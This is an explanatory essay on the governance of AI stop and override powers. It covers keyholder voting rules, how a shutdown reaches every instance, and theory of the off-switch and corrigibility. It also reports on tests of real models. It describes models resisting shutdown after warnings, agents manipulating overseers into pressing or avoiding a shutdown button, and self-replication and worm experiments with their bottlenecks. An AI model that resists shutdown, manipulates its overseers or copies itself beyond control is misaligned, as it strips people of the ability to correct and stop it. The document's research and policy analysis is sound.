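The public statement on superintelligence takes this idea much further. As quoted in *The perpetual technological cage*, it calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". These conditions would make it very hard to restart development of a whole technology. The statement gives no number for either condition, so people could argue for years about whether they had been met.

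But a false stop is more disruptive when the system is hard to restart. If restarting it takes a week of argument, keyholders will hesitate to stop it, and the probability of 0.9 in the example may fall to 0.7. With three votes needed, a stop would then succeed only 84 percent of the time.

It also creates an opportunity for blackmail. If two of five keyholders can stop the system and four must agree to restart it, two can keep it stopped until someone pays them. Outsiders may also want to trigger a stop. A 2024 proposal for remote controls on AI chips, summarised by Slashdot, warned that cybercriminals could target such a switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, claiming in its title that the switch itself will cause doomsday. That seems exaggerated for a single company's chatbot, but the worry becomes more serious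 as more essential services depend on one system.

A time limit would solve much of this problem. A stop by two keyholders could lapse after 72 hours unless a third confirmed it, with a ban on repeating the stop on the same grounds. Two keyholders using a stop for blackmail could then cause an outage of at most three days. The time limit would need an exception for when the other keyholders can't be reached, since that could be part of the emergency. Two keyholders could still block a restart after a confirmed stop, but by then at least three would have agreed that there was a danger.

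For a group of five, the rules might look like this:

| Power | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any two, for up to 72 hours unless a third confirms | Missing an emergency usually costs more than a short outage |
| Restart after a confirmed stop | Four, with a new report on the cause | The danger may still be there |
| Change instructions | Four, with the new text published where safe | One traitor can't approve two contradictory versions |
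| Change the group | Four and an outside body, after a waiting period | Control of the membership leads to control of everything else |

### The internet's root key

The people who manage the internet's root key have used a k-of-n rule since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and a chain of digital signatures lets computers check that the answers are genuine. The root key is at the top of that chain. About four times a year, volunteers from around the world meet in a secure building in California or Virginia to use it.

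IANA manages the root zone key, and its *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that normal operations need three of the seven smart cards for the device that holds it. IANA tries to have at least four cardholders present in case one can't take part. An outside auditor attends, and members of the public can watch. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets a higher threshold for recovering one of the underlying keys, which requires five of seven shares. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the volunteers describes their presence as a way to build public trust.

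*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes two problems that tested the system that year. In February a safe wouldn't open, and a locksmith spent about 20 hours drilling into it while staff worried that the volunteers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late. Then the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. IANA had spread them around the world to make it hard for them to conspire, and Davies calls this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from that kind of threat. Four of the seven sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles, and IANA signed nine months of material at once instead of three.

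One cause made all seven keyholders unavailable at once, so having seven of them didn't help. The simple five-person calculation leaves out this kind of shared failure.

The three-of-seven rule isn't absolute. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the boxes that hold the cardholders' cards if the cardholders can't attend and there is no time to wait, as long as staff film it. The operator could therefore physically bypass the cardholders, and the main protection is that people would find out. Davies says the design is mainly meant to guard against undetected access, since IANA can replace a key it knows has been compromised. Replacing a key is much easier than undoing what an AI system did with bad instructions, so an AI override would need stronger physical protection.

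The ceremony is a good model for changing instructions or keyholders, because people can schedule those changes weeks ahead, but it is far too slow for an emergency stop.

### Launch crews and vetoes

The American president can order a missile launch alone. The two-person rule for missile crews doesn't limit that power, because the crew confirms that the order is genuine, not that it is wise. If AI keyholders only had to confirm that an instruction came from the chief executive, they would give the public the same limited protection.

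A substantive resolution in the United Nations Security Council needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, although eleven members voted for it. Under a similar rule for stopping AI, a country with a veto could block any decision to stop its own systems. Each permanent member can also block amendments to the UN Charter, so removing the veto would require the consent of all five. The rule for changing a group that can overrule AI is therefore especially important when the group is set up, before any member can block changes to it.

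Shamir noticed that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and preferred thresholds that let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. A veto is less harmful when it protects against rash action. For example, in September 2026 a US senator tried to fast-track a bill on shutting down AI systems, and one colleague's objection stopped the attempt, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). It is reasonable to require unanimity for skipping normal debate, but not for halting an attack in progress.

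### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power and enough votes to do it, but four days later OpenAI agreed to take him back.

The directors overruled a person, not an AI system. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, they acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of the new board commissioned the review, so the arrangement was not neutral. The episode is still useful as a rare case of a small group using its formal power over a leading AI company against the wishes of the people running it.

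The evidence was part of the problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the four, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever passed on some of Murati's claims about events at other companies without checking them with the people involved, and later testified that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". The memo looks a lot like the misleading report in the five-person example, although nobody has shown that its main accusation was false. The directors also had their own evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, another of the four, testified about "a pattern of behavior".

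The board's process made things worse. WilmerHale found that the directors acted within their powers but moved quickly, gave important stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and did not give Altman a chance to respond. They didn't expect their decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had kept the memo from Altman, though, because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

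Employees protested, and most threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the directors in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The directors lost because the people whose cooperation they needed refused to give it, not because anyone outvoted them. AI keyholders could face the same problem if engineers have to carry out their order, or if the threat of the company's collapse can force them to withdraw it. The keyholders would be in a stronger position if they could publish their reasons on the first day and if the staff and investors had accepted the rules in advance. People may also be more willing to obey a stop that expires unless the keyholders confirm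 it, because it is a smaller demand than a permanent dismissal.

### Who should hold the keys

The company is the obvious first candidate because its staff know the system best and can act fastest. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto explains that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its access to computing resources. But the company also loses most from a stop. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Scientific American that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. In the five-person example, each company keyholder's probability would therefore be much lower than 0.9, and the same commercial pressure would affect all of them at once.

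A government doesn't lose sales when a model stops, and it can issue binding orders very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes a legal critique by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the effect was a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale. The commentary *The Captured Exception* says the order was a single page signed by one official, without a hearing. In effect, the stop needed only one person's agreement, which allowed it to happen fast but left users in other countries with no say.

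Giving keys to several states would make the override harder for one government to abuse but slower to use. States also have conflicting interests in whose systems are stopped. When the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, the headline objection in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) was that systems created in the United States would go ahead anyway. A group of states therefore needs a rule without national vetoes, but powerful states rarely accept such a rule.

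Citizens' panels could add legitimacy, because the public bears much of the risk and has the least say in every other arrangement. Members chosen by lot are also harder to bribe in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent several weekends over about five months on abortion before recommending a change in the law, which voters approved in a 2018 referendum. A panel this slow could set the conditions for a restart or help choose keyholders, but it couldn't handle an emergency.

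A mixed group of keyholders seems best. Of five, one might come from the company, one from a national safety agency, one from a partner country's agency and two from outside both industry and government. A citizens' panel could approve changes to the group. At least two keyholders should have separate sources of information and the right to question staff directly, because mixing employers isn't enough if all five read the same company briefing.

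### The override as a prize

An override may attract the people it is meant to restrain. Anyone who wants power over an AI system could try to become a keyholder, bribe one or change the rules for choosing keyholders, and the incentive to do so grows as the system becomes more capable.

A k-of-n rule gives less protection when the keyholders have something in common that an attacker can exploit. The usual argument for the rule is that an attacker must corrupt k people. If an attacker had an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each of five keyholders, the chance of getting at least three would be about 0.9 percent. But one government could compel all five if they lived in its territory, and one administrator could impersonate them all if their credentials shared a recovery process. Spreading keyholders across countries reduces the first risk but brings the travel and communication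 problems that IANA had in 2020.

A company's managers can already stop its models and change their instructions, so someone could seize that power even if no override were created. Dividing it among outsiders usually makes it harder to seize. The objection that an override could be seized is much stronger when the override gives someone a new power, especially over instructions. Keyholders who can only stop a system can blackmail its users or help a competitor, but they can't order it to spy on their opponents.

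This is a reason to create the power to stop the system first, and to be slow to give the same group power over its instructions. Fixed terms and regular replacement of key shares would limit how long a corrupted keyholder was useful to an attacker. Public records of every stop and who voted for it would make abuse easier to punish, but an attacker could also use them to choose whom to threaten. In dangerous cases, the group could give the names to a court immediately and publish them later.

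## Will the system stop when it is told to?

A vote to stop an AI system has no effect until people or software carry it out. Someone could stop a chatbot that ran on a single server by switching off the server, but a frontier model runs as thousands of instances in several data centres, some owned by other companies. Many of those instances are in the middle of a task.

### From the vote to the last instance

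Once the operator has confirmed that the order is genuine, it will probably withdraw the agents' credentials first, because this is quick. An agent needs passwords or access keys to read someone's email, move money or change code. Without them, it can still produce text but can't do much with it. However, the operator can only withdraw credentials it controls. Customers connect agents to their own accounts, and some temporary keys keep working until they expire. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used login details that only Hugging Face could replace.

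Next, the operator halts the instances. Data centres use software that restarts any program that crashes, so the operator also has to change that software's settings, or new instances will replace the halted ones. Halting a model doesn't undo what it has started. If an agent has scheduled a program to run every night, the program will still run after the agent is halted. A sudden halt can also leave work half done, such as a payment that has left one account without reaching the other.

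Cutting a data centre's network access helps with instances that the operator has missed, since they can't affect the outside world without a connection. But the operator may need the same network to send the stop order and see whether it worked, so engineers need a separate connection that the agents can't use.

Securing the weights prevents anyone from starting the model again without approval. The operator blocks access to the file and changes the encryption keys, including for backups, test versions and copies held by partner companies. Deleting the weights would be more final, but it would destroy evidence and make a mistaken stop extremely expensive. Neither measure affects copies outside the operator's control.

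Finally, someone has to check that nothing is still running. The operator's list of instances isn't enough, because an instance that escaped the stop may also be missing from the list. Records of electricity use, chip activity and network traffic are better evidence. This check can take days, as it did when OpenAI shut down its research model in July 2026.

A developer that has never tried to stop a whole family of models can't know how long these steps take. It could time them in rehearsals, which an auditor could watch.

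### The cost to customers

A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can go back to reading the notes for a day, but a company that has dismissed the people who used to do the model's work has no such fallback. As more customers come to depend on models in this way, a mistaken stop does more harm, and keyholders will reasonably want more evidence before they vote to stop the system. The order therefore becomes harder to give each year, even if the technical procedure works perfectly.

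Partial stops would be less disruptive. For example, the operator could take away the agents' tools but let the model keep answering questions. It could also exempt essential services, but this is riskier because the exempt instances have the same weights and flaws as the others.

Contracts could require essential services to keep a substitute and test it regularly. A model from another developer would be a better substitute than an older model from the same developer, because the older model might share the problem that led to the stop.

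### Automatic pauses

Suppose it takes 15 minutes to collect the votes for a stop, which would be quick for keyholders in different time zones. An agent that takes one action every two seconds would take 450 actions in that time. A group of 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, would take 315,000.

Many of these actions would be irreversible. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can filter an email that an agent has already sent.

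Noticing a problem may take longer than the vote. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, it took three days for anyone to notice what the agents were doing.

An automatic pause shortens the delay between detection and action. Monitoring software freezes the agents when it detects a warning sign, without waiting for a vote. People then decide whether to stop the system or let it resume. American stock exchanges similarly halt trading, normally for 15 minutes, when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent. The exchanges then reopen automatically, but an AI pause should hold until people confirm that it is safe to resume. Otherwise a dangerous agent could restart while the keyholders are asleep.

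A pause also changes what happens if people do nothing. If the alert at OpenAI on 27 June had frozen the test, the on-call staff might have restarted it anyway, but they would have had to give a reason.

False alarms limit how much a pause should cover. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine real ones, so pausing the whole system at every alarm would make it useless. Pausing only the flagged run would disrupt much less work. The software could extend the pause to related agents if the monitor flagged several of them together, and to the whole system if the alarms kept spreading.

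The people who review these alarms will find that more than 99 percent are false, and may get used to pressing "resume" without looking closely. Attackers could also set off pauses to disrupt a service. A better monitor would help with both problems and do more good than a faster vote.

Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. An agent drafting a report can stop at any point, but an agent controlling the valves in a chemical plant has to hand over control to a person or to simpler equipment before it stops. For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only backup, requiring approval beforehand is safer than relying on a pause.

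A stop order should also work through the hardware or the software around the model, so that it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. During long tasks, agents often replace earlier text with a summary to save space. Li and colleagues warn that the summary can leave out a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions and resisted shutdown, even though no attacker was involved.

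### The off-switch game

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Russell and three colleagues studied when an agent would accept an off switch anyway. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a person and a robot. The robot wants to do what is best for the person, but isn't sure what that is. It moves first and has three options:

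- It can act immediately, which bypasses the person.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is harmful. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot does better by waiting.

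Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is less than 2/11, or about 0.18. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring them. In this example, the robot's reason to bypass people comes mostly from good actions that they wrongly block (a loss of 9e), and much less from bad actions that they wrongly allow (a loss of 2e).

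The robot also tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident that the action is good. If the action is good with probability 0.99, the robot does better to act without waiting once e exceeds about 0.02. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. But if the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance that the person will wrongly block it is a reason not to wait.

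The game leaves out any penalty for delay. If the penalty for waiting for a vote were more than 2 points, the robot in the first example would act immediately even if the keyholders never made a mistake. A slow override therefore gives agents more reason to avoid it, as well as more time to do damage.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer to humans. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool. Not deferring to a toddler is sensible, but an AI system that can decide its keyholders are too unreliable to obey has taken over the decision that the override was supposed to give them.

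### Neither resisting nor seeking shutdown

A year before the off-switch game, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asked how to build a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction even if its programmers have given it the wrong goal. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't guarantee corrigibility. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might have to work out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

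As a simple test case, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. They set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

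An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down after someone presses the button, but it is hard to choose the size of the reward. Suppose the normal task is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that someone presses the button. By manipulating people, the agent can lower this chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent. Either kind of manipulation takes effort, which reduces the value of the task from 10 to 9 if the agent gets to finish it. The agent then expects these scores:

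| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by preventing the shutdown if the reward is 4, and by provoking one if the reward is 20. Soares and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever this kind of manipulation is possible and the reward is low or high enough. An agent that wants to be shut down might deliberately cause harm to get people to press the button.

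In the table, the agent leaves the button alone only when the reward matches the value of the task. Designers would have to keep the two equal as the agent's opportunities changed. Even then, an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no particular reason to repair it if it breaks.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception don't solve the problem either, because the agent would still have a reason to influence people and would look for methods that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to influence people in the first place.

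*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) takes nearly the opposite approach and proposes agents that have their own shutdown as a goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would presumably switch itself off, which is much better than most alternatives. The paper argues that designers can overcome the danger that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that an agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would try to do well in whatever time it had, but wouldn't care how long that was. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press a button for extra time. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, and chose more or less at random whether to extend it.

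Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that choosing at random between short and long runs makes agents less useful. An agent that could collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one would still choose between them at random. This would be a serious drawback in ordinary work, but it may be worth accepting in a system that could do great harm if nobody could stop it.

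Thorstad also doubts that shutting down AI systems is as difficult as the theory suggests. One theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, implies that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations, but it assumes that an agent's training is no evidence of how it will behave there. Thorstad thinks this is implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either.

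Thornley also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing to run will prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request can change what the agent prefers, just as a dog that would like to eat something disgusting drops it when told to. A stop order is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about people has good reason to obey it.

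This reply is convincing for an agent that cares about people, but keyholders mostly need an override for agents that may not. They shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation when they can cut off its access and hardware without its help.

### Tests on real models

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran over 100,000 trials with 13 models and found that some kept working after being warned of a shutdown. The three most capable did so in roughly nine trials out of ten under the original instructions. Thorstad finds this unsurprising because the instructions were to finish a task and gave no reason to put shutting down first. Thorstad also criticises the study for testing only one task, with no significant harm at stake, and argues that the problem lay largely with one of the 13 models.

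Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown, although newer models weren't always more obedient. When models were told to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for OpenAI's o3. Among newer models, it fell to zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 but only to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions further.

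All these models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about whether a current model would resist in a real emergency. The results are still a good reason to write stop orders in advance, since a keyholder may not have time to find the right wording.

Developers can't use a general safety score in place of a shutdown test. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them in a similar order, so a model that refuses harmful requests may still be bad at stopping when told to.

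### Rules that put stopping first

Once Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that a person can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Halting safely is important for systems such as the chemical plant's controller. But the article covers individual systems, so a hospital's button might stop the hospital's software and leave every other instance of the same model running.

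California's Senate Bill 1047 would have come closer to stopping the model itself. It applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources their customers were using for such models. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It didn't require them to stop copies they no longer controlled, since they usually couldn't have done so.

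Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. These are reasonable objections to the bill's scope, but they don't justify letting developers train the largest models without being able to stop them.

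*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 requires the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to count any violation of the code as a failure. If training followed the second rule, a model would gain nothing by ignoring a stop order so that it could finish its task, provided the graders noticed the violation. The draft also forbids models to hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). This should make violations easier to notice.

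The code isn't in use yet. Microsoft asked for public comments and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide the development of models from 2027 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Under its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses its most advanced models for risks including loss of control, which the framework defines much as the EU's code of practice does.

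A ban on resisting shutdown is much easier to write than to train into a model. Soares and colleagues set five requirements in 2015, the first two of which closely resemble this ban, and couldn't find a way to meet all five. So Microsoft would still need a shutdown procedure that works when a model breaks the code.

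## Can AI systems copy themselves now?

An operator can shut down only the instances it can find, so shutdown works much less well against a system that can set up new ones elsewhere. In tests, several open-weight models have broken into deliberately vulnerable machines, installed themselves there and got the copies running without human help. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI system that kept copying itself outside a test.

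### Four parts of the ability

A language model normally can't read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, so it can't copy itself just by producing text. It has to work as an agent that can handle files on a computer. Even then it must manage four different things, which Black, Stickland and colleagues separated in RepliBench, a set of tests they published in 2025:

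- The agent needs hardware for the copy. It could rent a machine, break into one or use one that its operator has provided.
- It needs the weights. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download them, but a closed frontier model would have to get its weights out of its developer's protected systems.
- It has to get the copy running, which takes enough memory, the right software and a program that connects the model to its tools.
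- The copy has to stay in place for a long time, even if the machine's owner is looking for it.

An agent can do well on each part and still usually fail the whole task. For example, if the four parts are independent and it succeeds at each 80 percent of the time, it will complete all four only about 41 percent of the time.

Ability is also different from inclination, which is whether a system would try to copy itself without being told to. Misuse requires only the ability, because a criminal who wants to spread an AI system can tell it to copy itself. A system needs both to escape its developer's control on its own initiative.

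Copying a model's file produces an exact duplicate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* also explores a slower route, in which a model writes the code and data for training its offspring. Offspring can differ from their parent, so models that reproduce this way could in principle evolve. Copying the file is the more practical danger for now, because most of the experiments used models with at most 1.2 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), while even a small model in ordinary use has billions.

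### Early tests

Pan and colleagues reported in December 2024 that AI agents could already make working copies of themselves. In a 2025 paper, they had a 70 percent success rate with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The agent had direct access to the machine where the copy would go, so the test showed that it could get a copy running but not that it could find somewhere to put one.

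RepliBench covered more of the problem but tested the parts separately. Black and colleagues gave five frontier models 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the groups. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of its components and were improving rapidly.

That score gives a model credit if any of ten attempts succeeded, so it can be much higher than the model's success rate on a single attempt. A model that solves a task 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The score is a fair measure for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure would alert somebody.

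The AI Security Institute also found that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

### Palisade Research's complete test

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published a test of the whole sequence. They started each agent on one machine and instructed it to break into a second machine and set up a model there, along with the software that made the model an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

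| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
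| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The result for Qwen3.6-27B is probably the most worrying, even though Opus 4.6 scored much higher. The Qwen model, which has 27 billion parameters, copied its own weights while running on a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen's instead. The 81 percent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install an AI model on a machine it has broken into, not whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

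Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which greatly changes the rates for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its 19 percent success rate represents 9 copies in the 47 runs where it did not refuse. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, especially in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it not to refuse. The rate over all runs is better for predicting what a closed model would do if a customer asked it to replicate.

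Each model also had fairly few runs. With 16 successes in 48 attempts, the true success rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be from about 22 to 47 percent. But chance can't explain the rise from 2 successes in 36 attempts for Opus 4 to 29 in 36 for Opus 4.6, nine months later.

Almost none of that rise came from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, transferred the weights in all 35 and produced 29 working copies. Opus 4 could already break into these easy targets, but it usually failed at moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run. Many companies pay AI agents to do that kind of work, so a developer would find it hard to remove this part of the ability without making the model worse at its job.

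### A chain of three copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies, since one that can't is much easier to deal with. They set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. It broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there, which did the same to the third, and that copy did the same to the fourth. The three successive copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. Air and colleagues then ended the experiment, although the last copy was still working and could have continued.

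One successful chain shows that this is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen. In separate tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rate without refusals was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. Multiplying these rates gives roughly a one in 1,000 chance of completing all three steps with one attempt at each.

However, a real agent could try again. The number of copies grows if each one makes more than one other copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a 9 percent success rate, that takes about 12 attempts. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so 12 attempts might fit into half a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. Even an unreliable replicator could therefore spread if it had enough suitable targets.

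An AI agent trying to copy itself might not have enough suitable machines to break into. Each target in Air and colleagues' experiment had one simple flaw, no defences and nobody watching. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure each machine had chips capable of running the model. Few machines on the internet have such chips, and fewer still are both reachable and easy to break into. The researchers think finding these machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test whether the agent could do it.

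### Spread through a whole network

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, let an agent choose among many targets. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they exploit stops them. Guan and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine, and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

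In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained full control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm also broke into machines through flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

These were mostly copies of the agent's software, not of the model. To save chips, the researchers ran the model on shared hardware during the main experiments, and the copies sent their requests to it. The researchers tested complete copying, including the model, separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Only 5 of the 33 machines represented computers powerful enough to run the model, so most copies in a similar real network would depend on a few machines. Finding and disconnecting those machines could disable many copies at once, unless the worm had already reached another powerful machine.

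Guan and colleagues also gave the model ready-made tools for installing the worm, because it often made mistakes when it tried to do so without them. With the tools, it succeeded on 88 percent of the machines it had broken into. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a skilled person could build around a small model than of what the model would manage alone.

Every machine on the network had at least one exploitable flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, so the seven days are weak evidence of how long it would last if anyone were looking for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary precautions, such as dividing up networks, revoking stolen credentials and fixing known flaws, would still interrupt its spread.

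Even without defenders, the number of copies of the worm grew roughly linearly at first, and growth then slowed as the easy targets ran out. Calculations that assume a steady doubling rate, which are common in discussions of self-replication, may therefore greatly overstate how fast copies would spread through a limited network.

### Replication without data-centre chips

The shortage of suitable hardware would matter less if models could run on ordinary devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of this on internet-connected consumer devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested.

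Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication, but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the simplification included removing some security steps.

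In Palisade's test, by contrast, a 27-billion-parameter model did complete the sequence. The results probably differ because Palisade's targets had powerful chips and standard software, while a television box has neither.

If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and replicators on small devices to be possible soon afterwards. The forecast is for success in simplified tests. They expect such a replicator to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days. If the number doubled every three days and the replicator didn't run out of targets, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month.

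A month may be enough time to respond, but it isn't clear who would respond. The devices would belong to thousands of people who had never heard of the model, and many cheap devices rarely get security updates. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make such spread difficult but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

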